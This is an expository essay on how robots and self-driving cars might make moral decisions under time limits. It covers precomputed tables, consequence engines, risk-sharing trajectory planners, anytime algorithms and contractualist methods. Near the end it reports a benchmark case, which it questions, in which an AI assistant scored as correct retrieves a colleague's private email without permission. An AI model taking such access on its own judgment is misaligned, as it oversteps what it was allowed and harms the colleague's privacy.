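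No table, however large, covers a feature that nobody listed, like the cat that was missing from the vacuum cleaner's model. Suppose a storm has brought down a live power cable across the next lane, and none of the table's features concerns cables. The sensors detect a pedestrian ahead and no vehicles or people in the next lane. The table's answer for that combination is "swerve", so the car finds it instantly and drives onto the cable. Increasing the number of features from twenty to forty would help only if one of the new features concerned cables.

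A table that covers every combination of its features always gives the car an answer. In an unforeseen situation, however, that answer was worked out for a different situation that has the same features in the table. A company can make this rarer by restricting where the car drives, but it can't prevent it entirely, because a storm can bring down a cable on any street.

ACAS X has had a mild version of this problem. In simulated approaches to parallel runways, it gave 10,363 alerts, while TCAS gave 7,580. Its designers had not modelled these approaches, in which two aircraft safely fly close together. Kochenderfer and colleagues thought that fixing this might require additional information from the other aircraft. That would add a variable to the table, and one with ten possible values would make the table ten times as long. The designers noticed the gap because they tested for it, and it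 led to needless alerts rather than a crash.

### The dispute over universal plans

Computer scientists argued about these limits in the late 1980s. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed that a robot should carry one "universal plan" instead of a fixed sequence of steps. The plan covers every situation that might arise on the way to a goal, so the robot only has to observe its surroundings and carry out whichever part applies. In Schoppers's example, a baby wanders through the robot's work area and knocks over its blocks. A robot with a fixed sequence would be stuck, while one with a universal plan would continue from wherever the blocks landed.

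*Universal Planning* (Ginsberg, 1989) calls working out decisions in advance an almost universally bad idea. Its main argument concerns the size of the plans. A robot with *n* yes-or-no sensors can distinguish 2ⁿ situations. The number of possible plans that specify only whether to act in each situation is 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, or about 4.3 billion for five sensors. A description *k* bits long can distinguish at most 2ᵏ plans, so most plans for twenty sensors need about 2²⁰ bits, or one for each situation, and no notation can shorten all of them. Ginsberg counted the logic gates in a circuit rather than bits, but the growth is of the same order. Settling for roughly the right action in each situation doesn't help, because the robot still has to know whether to act at all.

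Some plans are much shorter than average, so the dispute was about whether useful plans are among them. Ginsberg doubted it, because small details can change which action is best. If the baby keeps moving the first block while you fetch the second, you might carry both at once or shut the baby in the bathroom. The best choice depends on where the baby is and even on whose baby it is, since it is easier to discipline your own. In chess, moving one piece by one square can change the best move completely.

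Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, answered that a universal plan stores reactions for classes of situations, and that a faster response justifies some extra storage. Chapman, whose own program Ginsberg had also criticised, went further and denied that acting requires plans at all. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg found some common ground by distinguishing plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that only store the results of earlier planning for some. His original criticism applied only to the first kind. He thought it perfectly practical to prepare for all the reasonably likely contingencies, "or even for all the vaguely likely ones", provided that the robot could make a new plan when something else happened.

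Schoppers's best reply came five years later in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), which pointed out that the counting argument treats the sensors as independent, which they rarely are. For example, if block A is on block B, B cannot be on A. Useful plans can also contain variables, so the single instruction "if something is on top of the block you need, move it" replaces a separate instruction for every pair of blocks. With *N* blocks there are about *N*ᴺ states, but the plans grow only in proportion to *N*³. For nine blocks, *N*ᴺ is about 387 million and *N*³ is 729.

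*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) proves that universal plans cannot in general be complete, small and quick to use all at once, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. A complete plan is trivial to build if it can be either large or slow, because a huge table is quick to read and a small program can work out the answer given unlimited time.

Ginsberg was therefore right about arbitrary problems, but many real problems are not arbitrary, as Schoppers argued. The ACAS Xu table can be made a thousand times smaller because two encounters that differ by a few metres usually call for the same turn, and much of driving is similar. Moral choices can be more like chess, where a small difference can change the best move. Swerving into a parked car, for example, can go from the best option to the worst if somebody is inside. Instead of a row for each case, engineers could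 store a formula for adding up harms or general rules for the robot to apply as it goes. Both take far less space than a table, but the robot must then do some of the work on the road, when time is short.

### Whether deciding in advance is premeditation

Even if engineers had a table that was small, fast and complete, a moral objection from the philosopher Patrick Lin would still apply. In a 2015 short film about self-driving cars, Lin pointed out that we would see a driver's sudden swerve as a panicked reaction, without forethought or malice. If a programmer tells a car to make the same move, it looks more like "premeditated homicide". The main advantage of deciding in advance is that programmers have time to think, but because they had that time, they can't excuse the decision as a panicked reaction.

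The objection is most persuasive when the same stored answer applies to thousands of cars. In another of Lin's examples, a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a table that minimises harm would direct every car in that situation at the rider who wore one. The manufacturer would then have a policy of penalising helmet use, whereas a driver who hit the same rider would have made a single bad choice in a panic.

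One reply is that premeditated murder involves wanting a particular person dead, or at least choosing that person as the victim, and an engineer who programs a car to brake and stay in its lane does neither. Engineers who design crash barriers also know that somebody will eventually be hurt by hitting one, and they are not considered murderers. Panic makes a human driver less blameworthy for a fatal swerve, but it does not make the swerve less harmful. An engineer who had months to think and deliberately left the outcome to chance would be harder to excuse than one who tried to reduce the harm.

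The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin offered a further defence in 2015. When the engineers choose the rule, nobody knows who will be in the road and who will be in the parked car. A rule that minimises the number of deaths lowers everyone's risk at that point, so everyone has reason to accept it, including the people it will later harm. This argument works only if the rule does lower everyone's risk. People who usually walk alone may do worse than people who usually travel in groups, and the helmeted motorcyclists would have good reason to refuse the rule.

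In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, set up by the transport ministry, took a position between these views. In its eighth rule, the commission held that genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, depend on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved. Engineers therefore can neither standardise them nor program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. The commission's reasoning resembles Lin's. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court makes that judgement afterwards, knowing the circumstances, and the commission did not think engineers could readily turn it into a general instruction beforehand.

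The commission accepted some decisions made in advance. It required cars to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. It prohibited choosing between victims based on age, sex or physical or mental condition, and Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving includes a similar ban. It also ruled out offsetting victims against one another, but added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These last two positions are hard to reconcile unless it matters, as it does for Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whether the victims are already identifiable when the choice is made.

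A critic can also reply that the car will do something in a dilemma whether or not anybody programs it to. If the engineers leave the case out, the car follows its default, such as braking in its lane, and they also chose that default in advance. The same goes for a car that calculates consequences on the road, because somebody wrote its moral utility function months earlier. Lin's objection therefore applies to nearly every method and gives little reason to prefer one over another. The commission's point about circumstances counts more heavily against tables, because a stored answer can reflect only the circumstances that somebody thought to list.

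## The view that consequences can be calculated on the spot

A robot that calculates consequences during the emergency needs a way to predict what each of its actions would do, and a moral utility function to score the results. It doesn't need a stored answer for every combination of circumstances. If the boy's father runs into the road after him, the car can add the father to its prediction, even if no engineer considered that combination. The complexity results suggest that no method can calculate consequences exactly, quickly and for every problem. Several research groups have nevertheless built robots and planners that do so approximately for small problems, and some have measured how long the calculation takes.

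### A robot that simulates before it acts

Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory gave a robot a "consequence engine", an internal simulator that predicts how its next action would affect itself and others. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) explains the idea with an example in which a robot and a person on its right are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot would be safe if it stood still or turned left. If it went straight on, it would fall into the hole, and if it turned right, it would probably collide with the person. A robot that only avoids collisions and protects itself would never turn right, but a collision might keep the person out of the hole.

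The engine works in a loop:

1. It takes the current positions and movements of the robot and the people nearby from a tracking system.
2. For each action the robot could take next, it simulates what would happen to the robot and to each person.
3. It scores how safe everyone would be at the end of each simulation.
4. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it allows any action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise, it recommends the action that leaves the person in the least danger.

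A version for humanoid robots shows how little the engine needs to calculate. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, let the robot consider at most five destinations: two fixed locations and three points along the person's predicted path. The engine assumes that the person walks in a straight line, and that both will stop if they come within half a metre of each other. The robot can therefore save someone by standing in the way. If the person would end up *d* metres from the danger, the safety score is:

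safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (*d* − 0.25)))

This gives the person a score of 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 cm away and 0.92 at 50 cm. The robot's own safety and any orders it has received count only if the person's score is above 0.75. In one experiment, the robot disobeyed an order to go elsewhere, blocked the person's path to the danger, and then carried out the order.

Other robots played the people in all these trials. In the first trials, the robot with the engine kept one "person" out of a virtual hole in every run. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) also describes a test in a corridor with five moving robots, where the engine updated its predictions every 0.5 s. The robot with the engine took a slightly longer route than one without it, but no other robot came within its safety distance.

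The straight-line prediction is less reliable when the other party is predicting too. When two robots with consequence engines approached each other head-on, each expected the other to carry straight on. They passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the fifth, they turned into each other's path and kept blocking each other as they tried to get past, as people sometimes do on a pavement.

### Choosing between two people

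Winfield's team then added a second "person", and the two headed for the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although there was clearly time to save one. Videos showed that this happened because the robot sometimes set off towards one person, detected the other, changed course and arrived too late for either. Winfield calls this dithering. The humanoid robot also switched targets in three of five trials. Winfield calls it "pathologically indecisive", partly because the engine runs continuously and may choose a new action about once a second.

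A short delay can lose both people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot moves at 8 cm/s, that it must travel 80 cm in one direction to intercept one person or 80 cm in the opposite direction to intercept the other, and that both will reach the danger in 12 s. Going straight to either person takes 10 s. If the robot turns round after 2 s, it needs another 2 s to get back to where it started and 10 s to reach the other person, so it arrives 2 s too late. To reach the other person in time, it must turn round within the first second.

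The obvious remedy is to make the robot commit to a choice. It could keep its current target unless another is clearly better, even after allowing for the time lost in turning round. The humanoid's code already had a simple safeguard of this kind, since the engine imposes an action only if it scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. Winfield reports that the dilemma trials used identical code, so this margin was apparently not enough. The engine applies it between the two best options, whereas commitment requires comparing a new option with what the robot is already doing.

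A robot can also be too committed to helping the person it chose first. If that person stops on their own, the robot should turn to the second. In the three runs where it saved both, it rescued the first quickly enough to go on to the second. A sensible rule would let the robot reconsider when something important changes, such as a person stopping, but not when the scores shift slightly.

A robot that commits to a choice also needs a way to break ties. A reader of Winfield's post pointed to Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which robots choose at random between equal harms and then stick to the choice. Winfield's team deliberately gave their robot no rule for choosing whom to save, partly because they thought ethicists should decide this rather than engineers. The humanoid would still favour the slower of the two people, as a side effect of how its code selected actions.

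### Sharing out risk on the road

The consequence engine predicts a single outcome for each action, but a car has to deal with probabilities. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that takes them into account. The planner generates many candidate trajectories (paths with a speed at every point). For each one, it estimates the risk to every road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. It follows the best trajectory for one time step, then plans again.

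The collision probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where the other road users may go. The planner rates harm from 0 to 1, using a model that Geisslinger and colleagues fitted to US crash records. The model's inputs include the angle and place of impact and whether a vehicle protects the person, but not age or sex. The most important input is the sudden change in speed that the collision causes. For road user A in a collision with B, with masses *m*, speeds *v* and an angle α between their directions, it is:

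Δ*v*(A) = *m*(B) / (*m*(A) + *m*(B)) × √(*v*(A)² + *v*(B)² − 2 × *v*(A) × *v*(B) × cos α)

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 13.4 m/s hits a stationary 30 kg boy, the boy's speed changes by 13.1 m/s and the car's by less than 0.3 m/s. The planner therefore assigns nearly all the harm to the boy.

Five principles determine which trajectory is best:

- The average risk to all road users should be low.
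- The differences between their risks should be small.
- The greatest harm that anyone might suffer should be small, even if it is unlikely.
- The risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule, should count somewhat less.
- No trajectory should exceed a maximum acceptable risk if a safer one is available.

The first four go into a weighted sum, to which the planner normally adds penalties for discomfort and slow progress. The last is a limit, so the car would stay behind a cyclist if overtaking were too risky. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner drops the discomfort and progress penalties and compares trajectories only by risk.

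These principles can recommend different actions. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Suppose moving towards the cyclist creates a 5% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.8 to the cyclist, and moving towards the truck creates a 9% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 to the car's passenger. Multiplying chance by harm gives risks of 0.04 and 0.045, so the car should move towards the cyclist to minimise the average risk, but towards the truck to minimise the greatest possible harm.

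The result depends on the weights and on an exponent, γ. The third principle ignores probability, so it could easily dominate the sum. To prevent this, the planner shrinks the greatest harm by raising it to the power γ. In the example, with equal weights and only these two people counted, the car moves towards the truck if γ is 20 and towards the cyclist if γ is 30, so whoever sets γ is making a moral choice, even though it looks like a technical one.

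Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks that each planner created for each group of road users. The ethical planner put pedestrians and cyclists at much lower risk than the selfish one did, while the risk to the car was similar.

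The harm from actual collisions in the simulations mostly fitted this pattern, except that road users outside the car, taken together, suffered similar harm with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the test left out the principle about responsibility.

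The test results do not include the time taken per decision. *Who should the autonomous vehicle kill*, an article in the popular-science magazine Cosmos, quotes Geisslinger as saying that the planner chooses among thousands of possible behaviours in "a fraction of a second". According to the planner's public code page, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, all 2,000 scenarios take around 48 hours with ten running in parallel, or about 14 minutes per scenario. That is over 0.65 s per decision, unless each scenario contains more than about 1,300 decisions. But this includes the time for running the simulation and writing large log files, and research code in Python is rarely as fast as code written for a vehicle.

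### Whose estimate of the risk counts

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner's use of ethics in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. As Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the objection is that the planner takes some principles out of context, and that they may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The example of the truck and the cyclist supports the second point. A weighted sum still produces a decision when principles conflict, but that decision depends heavily on the weights, which the principles do not determine.

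The two sides are closer on who should choose the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues left them to be settled by social consensus, and in a dissertation Geisslinger derived a set of weights from an experiment on people's preferences. According to Hölzer (2025), writing in *Enter Technico*, Kirchmair and Paulo argue in their later book that "we the people have to decide who to save".

Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the planner estimates every risk from what the car knows, although other road users may know less. If a car cuts in from another driver's blind spot, its sensors may show that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver cannot predict it. The researchers therefore built a planner that also estimates how uncertain others are about the car's next move. It can minimise the risk from the car's perspective, the risk from everyone else's, or the average of the two, which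 they call collective risk.

In 683 simulated scenarios, planning by collective risk lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with planning by the car's own risk, but raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The car also gave way more readily in some cases. At one T-junction, it let another vehicle pass before turning, whereas it turned first when planning by its own risk. Planning only by the risk to others worked worst overall, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than collective planning did.

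These percentages come from the same kind of risk score that the planner minimises, so some improvement was to be expected. They do not measure injuries. Other vehicles again did not react to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models that predict it are still at an early stage. They report no running time.

### Comparing several moral theories

The planners for cars use a single formula to score harm. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* compares policies under several moral theories that may disagree. In its test case, a diabetic called Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Hal may die if he waits for the next delivery, and Carla may die if he takes hers.

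The planner first discards every policy that another policy equals or beats in every respect. It then assesses each possible outcome of the remaining policies as if in hindsight. Under a given theory, a policy is open to objection in one of these outcomes if another policy led to a better result and could have been expected to do so beforehand. The planner multiplies the number of objections in each outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the results for each policy and chooses the policy with the lowest total. If Hal gambles on a good chance of saving a life and fails, the failure does not by itself count against the decision.

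Hal steals the insulin when his and Carla's lives count equally, but waits when Carla's life takes priority. If a theory that forbids stealing is added to the first case, Hal still steals, but the total rises from 0.109 to 0.237 because more of the possible outcomes are open to objection.

The problem covers 200 minutes in ten-minute steps, with 286 combinations of state and time. On a 2020 MacBook Air, the planner solved the different versions of the problem in 52 to 77 ms on average. That would fit within the 0.65 s the car has, although the planner was designed to work in advance.

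But its designers expect exponential growth, so a larger problem could quickly exceed this limit. If each action can have two outcomes, a policy with 20 steps can unfold in more than a million ways, and the planner has to compare the arguments from all of them. The designers recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny, and suggest looking only a few steps ahead or checking a random sample of outcomes. They also gave the planner its list of states and every probability, whereas a car would have to work these out from its sensors.

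### Steering round an obstacle with a slow computer

A real car's computer can run out of time while it is planning. *Dodging the Moose* (Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an experimental electric car detected a stationary obstacle while driving at up to 7 m/s (16 mph). Its planner had 0.2 s for each plan and used model predictive control, which looks for the best sequence of movements over a short period, carries out the first one and then plans again. Gharavi and colleagues also limited each search to ten rounds of improvement so that the small onboard computer would not stall.

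With so little computation, the planner tended to steer too sharply. Gharavi and colleagues therefore added a simple rule that imitates a driver who steers aside as fast as possible. They calculated how far this would move the car sideways at different speeds, and the car used a weighted mixture of the rule and the planner's solution. When the car was only 1.4 s from the obstacle, the planner found no way to avoid it, but the rule produced a manoeuvre close to the steering limit, which helped the car get past.

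This was a test of steering rather than a moral dilemma. An ordinary car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 3 m to stop from 7 m/s, and the obstacle was almost 10 m away. In the hardest tests, the planners also increased the car's speed, because steering alone could not move it aside soon enough. Speeding up may be reasonable if the manoeuvre succeeds, but if it fails and the obstacle is a child, the car hits the child faster than if it had done nothing. The planners could not take this into account because their scoring had no term for the harm that a collision would cause at different speeds.

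### What the systems left out

The table compares these times with the 0.65 s budget. For the consequence engine and the emergency tests, it gives the interval between decisions, which may be longer than the computing time.

| System | Time | What it compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence engine, corridor test | 0.5 s between updates | the robot's possible next actions | others' reactions to its predictions |
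| Consequence engine, humanoid robot | about 1 s between decisions | up to five destinations | probabilities; any path but a straight line |
| Geisslinger and colleagues | "a fraction of a second" | many trajectories | others' reactions; errors in detecting them |
| Tolksdorf and colleagues | not reported | trajectories over the next 2 s | others' reactions; collisions between other vehicles |
| *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* | 0.052 to 0.077 s | policies for two people | anything outside its 286 combinations |
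| Gharavi and colleagues | 0.2 s between plans | steering and braking | people; moving obstacles; harm |

If the planner starts a new calculation every 0.2 s and uses a snapshot taken at the start, a child who runs out just after that will not be considered until the next round, so the decision may take almost 0.4 s. The delay could be nearly 1 s with the engine from the corridor test and 2 s with the humanoid's. The humanoid can tolerate this delay because it walks at 8 cm/s, but in 2 s the car would travel almost 27 m and pass the place where the boy was standing.

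In the vehicle that He and Shi timed, the sensors and the rest of the software used all but about 130 ms of the budget on average. A separate moral calculation of 77 ms would fit on an average run, but not on the slowest ones. A planner like that of Geisslinger and colleagues would fit more easily because it replaces the car's ordinary planner, so only its additional work uses the remaining time.

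Comparing only five options may be enough when the real choice is between braking and swerving. Looking only 2 s ahead covers the collision with the boy but could miss a second crash after the car has stopped across the next lane. Leaving out collisions between other vehicles makes a swerve look safer than it is if the swerve forces two of them into each other.

The models also leave out some uncertainty. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm model uses a vehicle's type, mass and speed, but has no input for whether anyone is inside. It therefore can't distinguish an occupied parked car from an empty one, and the choice between braking and swerving in the earlier example depends on that difference. A live cable across the next lane would be missing from the planner's model, as it was from the stored table.

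Calculating the risks around a car takes time, especially on crowded streets. *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (2025) describes a planner that maps these risks. In running-time tests, the map took up a significant part of the computing time, which depends on the number of surrounding vehicles and on the map's size and detail.

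The sceptics' worry about computing time is exaggerated for a choice between two or three actions that affect two people. Even a planner that applies several moral theories can handle such a problem in under a tenth of a second. It is much harder to know, within the same 0.65 s, that the problem is that small. Busy scenes also make the calculation time harder to predict. This is a particular problem for the consequence engine, because it makes no recommendation until it has simulated every action on its list. If time runs out after four of five simulations, the robot has scores for four actions but no recommendation.

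## The view that a robot should think only as long as thinking pays

A robot can avoid running out of time without a recommendation by starting with a usable answer and improving it until the drawbacks of further computing would outweigh the benefits. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who pointed out that people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate, and called the study of how they cope "bounded rationality". As Russell and Subramanian recount in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Simon worked mainly on "satisficing", in which an agent sets an aspiration level beforehand and searches until it finds an option that meets it.

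A car could satisfice by taking the first manoeuvre it finds that scores better than −50. If this threshold is too high, the car may search past its deadline, and if it is too low, the car may hurt somebody it could have spared by searching a moment longer. In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good proposed the more general aim of maximising expected utility after allowing for the time and effort spent deliberating. Later researchers developed algorithms based on this idea.

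### Answers that improve with time

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a method that can be interrupted at any time and returns the best answer found so far. In the paper's example, a robot sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, so the robot sees each object only on the last stretch. The longer it analyses the image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but it has less time for each object if the belt speeds up or several objects arrive together. A program that always takes two seconds would give no answer in time if the robot had only one second, and could not use the extra time if it had five.

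If several events need a response, the robot also has to divide its computing time between them. Dean and Boddy showed that when returns diminish, it should always work on the event whose answer is improving fastest. This assumes that the best response to one event does not depend on the response to another. That may be true for a sorting robot, but a car can steer only one way at a time, so its response to the boy limits what it can do about a cyclist.

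Most robots also run several programs in sequence. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems built from several anytime algorithms. A self-driving car that spends longer examining the scene may estimate more accurately who is in the road, but it then has less time to decide what to do.

### When to stop

Suppose that the quality of the car's answer after *t* seconds of thinking is *Q*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ)). Here *Q* is the most that thinking could add, and τ sets the pace: the car gains 63% of *Q* after τ seconds and 86% after twice as long. If each second of delay costs *c*, the net value of thinking is:

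*V*(*t*) = *Q*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ)) − *ct*

The car should continue while quality is rising faster than the cost. Quality rises at a rate of (*Q*/τ)e^(−*t*/τ), which falls as time passes. Setting this equal to *c* gives the best time to stop:

*t* = τ ln(*Q*/(*c*τ))

With the invented values *Q* = 100, τ = 0.2 s and *c* = 50, quality at first rises by 500 points per second, ten times the loss from delay. That rate falls to 50 after 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46 s.

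| Thinking time | Quality | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 39 | 5 | 34 |
| 0.20 s | 63 | 10 | 53 |
| 0.46 s | 90 | 23 | 67 |
| 0.65 s | 96 | 33 | 64 |
| 1.00 s | 99 | 50 | 49 |

If *c* were above 500, any time spent thinking would do more harm than good, and the car should act at once. Higher stakes do not necessarily justify longer thought. Doubling *Q* alone adds about 0.14 s to the stopping time, but if the harm from delay doubles too, the stopping time stays the same.

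A hard deadline changes the rule, because delay does no harm until the deadline and a great deal afterwards. With *c* = 0, the car should use all the time it has. If delay also does steady harm, the car should stop at 0.46 s or at the deadline, whichever comes first. In the vehicle that He and Shi timed, the rest of the software left only about 0.13 s for the moral calculation on an average run. After 0.13 s the answer has a quality of 48 and is still improving five times as fast as the harm from delay grows, but the car has to act. On the slowest runs no time is left, so the car needs a default before the moral calculation begins.

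Russell and Subramanian proved matching results for programs that choose among procedures with known running times. With a fixed deadline, the best choice is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If delay instead reduces the value of the result at a steady rate, the best choice is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the value lost while it runs.

### Deadlines that the robot does not know

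The car's deadline may be uncertain, because it depends on how slippery the road is and whether the boy keeps running. Russell and Subramanian give an example with a five-second procedure of quality 0.5 and a seven-second one of quality 0.7. If the deadline is 8 seconds, the longer procedure is better. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, the shorter one is better, because it has a 50% chance of finishing and an expected quality of 0.25, while the longer one has a 30% chance and an expected quality of 0.21.

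Running a quick procedure first and a slower one afterwards can be better still. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that had to read each postcode before the next letter arrived. Its accuracy rose with computing time along the same kind of curve as in the stopping rule. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same computer. The sequence's advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable.

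Many programs return nothing until they finish, but engineers can make them interruptible by running them repeatedly with growing time limits, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 ms. The worst moment for an interruption is just before the 8 ms run finishes, when nearly 15 ms have passed and the best available answer comes from the 4 ms run. Russell and Subramanian proved that a computer four times as fast makes up for this lost time. The consequence engine could work similarly, simulating every action half a second ahead, then one second, then two.

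The results for uncertain deadlines assume that the robot receives a signal when the deadline arrives and can still act on it. They don't cover a robot that gets no signal, which the paper describes as "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". A car on an icy road may be in that position, since it might not detect how little grip it has until it brakes.

### The cost of deciding how long to think

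A robot can also judge each calculation separately. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this approach in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the "value of computation" as the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the computing used. When no calculation has a positive value, the robot should act.

Suppose the car's camera has a clear image of the inside of the parked car, but the software has not yet analysed it. With the earlier 20% chance that somebody is inside, the car would swerve if it skipped the analysis, because swerving scores −210 and braking −301. If it analysed the image first, it would brake when the parked car was occupied and swerve when it was empty, for an expected score of 0.2 × (−301) + 0.8 × (−10) = −68. The analysis is therefore worth doing if the delay lowers the score by less than 142 points.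 If the chance were only 0.1%, the analysis would be worth less than one point, because it would almost never change the decision. The loss from delay has to include any time lost by changing course, which Winfield's indecisive robot did not include in its calculations.

But the car needs time to work out that the analysis is worth 142 points. It could first calculate whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best sequence of calculations is often harder than the original decision. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) also describes choosing calculations optimally as intractable, but points to simple methods that consider one calculation at a time and do better than not reasoning about which calculations to run.

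Those methods can stop too early. Finding the parked car's window in the image does not change the decision by itself, and neither does examining the window if the software has not found it. A program that values each step separately would do neither, although the two together are worth 142 points. The usual value of computation also does not apply when a robot's planning computations must together finish by a deadline, as in *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024).

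The standard reply to the regress is to fix the stopping rule beforehand. Russell and Subramanian call a program "bounded optimal" if no other program would perform better, on average, on the same computer in the situations it is meant for. Engineers compare programs before the robot sets out, so on the road it only has to follow an instruction such as "improve the answer for up to 0.13 s, then act".

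This ends the regress, but the engineers need to know which situations the robot will meet and how quickly its answers improve in them. In an unforeseen situation, they may be wrong about both. Suppose an unusual scene makes the car think three times as slowly, so that τ rises from 0.2 s to 0.6 s. The best stopping time is then 0.72 s, and the slower thinking lowers the best net value from 67 to 34. A car that still stops at 0.46 s gets 31, so it loses only 3 more points by stopping at the wrong time. A fixed rule can therefore still work well when the engineers make a fairly large error about the pace of thinking, as long as quality keeps rising along the same kind of curve.

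### Why moral answers may get worse before they get better

Dean and Boddy assumed that more thinking gives better answers, except when acting takes time or the robot's information goes out of date. This assumption can fail in moral evaluation even when nothing in the world changes, because an unfinished search may have left out a person.

Suppose the car starts with "brake" as its default and somebody is sitting in the parked car. The program first counts the boy and the damage to the wing, which gives −301 for braking and −10 for swerving, so it switches to "swerve". It then counts the person in the parked car, corrects the score for swerving to −1,010 and switches back to "brake". If the deadline falls between these steps, the car swerves into the occupied car and does more harm than if it had not thought at all.

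One remedy is for the program to make a rough list of everyone nearby before examining anyone closely. Another is for it to assume the worst about anything it has not yet checked, so that swerving scores −1,010 until it confirms that the parked car is empty. The program then keeps its default until it has good reason to change, although it will sometimes brake when swerving would have hurt nobody. Neither remedy helps if the sensors miss somebody. The program may also stop searching before it finds the best option, such as steering into an empty driveway.

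Choosing how long to think is also a moral choice, because the people harmed by delay may not be the ones who benefit from it. Further delay puts the boy at greater risk, while a closer look at the parked car mainly protects the person inside it. This trade-off is not visible in the single number *c*. Whoever sets *c* decides how much danger to the boy is acceptable in return for a better-informed decision. The car can make delay less dangerous by starting to brake while it computes, though hard braking may make a later swerve less safe.

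### Approximating an agreement

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) include the choice of how to think in their moral theory. Contractualism bases morality on what the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. A robot usually cannot gather these people to negotiate, so Levine and colleagues propose that it choose among approximations that take less time and effort. It could simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or follow a rule based on an earlier agreement.

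They suggest choosing the method *m* with the highest expected value of:

Π Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ)

Here *x*ₘ is the arrangement the method produces, Δ*u*ᵢ is what person *i* gains from it compared with having no agreement, Π multiplies the gains together, and *C* is the cost of using the method. A slow simulation is worthwhile if it improves the agreement by more than its extra cost.

This approach clearly handles unexpected situations better than a plain list of rules. A road may be marked "emergency vehicles only", but people would probably agree to let through an ordinary car carrying urgently needed medical staff. A robot that treats the rule as a summary of an agreement can consider what people would agree to when the rule does not fit. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a related use of simulated bargaining for social robots and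 chatbots.

Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 written cases about AI agents. Following rules took little computation and worked well on the easy cases, but often failed on the hard ones, where breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Simulated bargaining was nearly always accurate but used the most computation. When the models could choose between the two methods, accuracy and computation were in between.

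These results depend on what counted as accurate. In one hard case, an AI assistant can save a project by retrieving a work email from the private archive of a colleague who cannot be reached. The researchers counted retrieving it as correct, because the colleague would benefit and so would presumably agree. Somebody who values privacy more might disagree. The researchers derived their answers from the bargaining theory, so bargaining's top score is not surprising.

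The models also had no deadline. Their instructions were to bargain if a case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate, and otherwise to follow a rule. The case of the boy in the road is both unusual and serious, so the car would bargain, which is the slow method, when it had the least time. Engineers could correct this by making *C* very large for any method that would miss the deadline.

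Forced choices between harms are a harder problem. If swerving saves the boy but injures the person in the parked car, one gain is positive and the other negative, so no agreement benefits both. If both people lost, the product of their gains would be positive even though neither benefited, so it would not measure mutual benefit. The two could still have agreed on a rule before either knew which position they would be in. Levine and colleagues mention such a "veil of ignorance" as another possible method, but their experiment included neither this method nor a robot.

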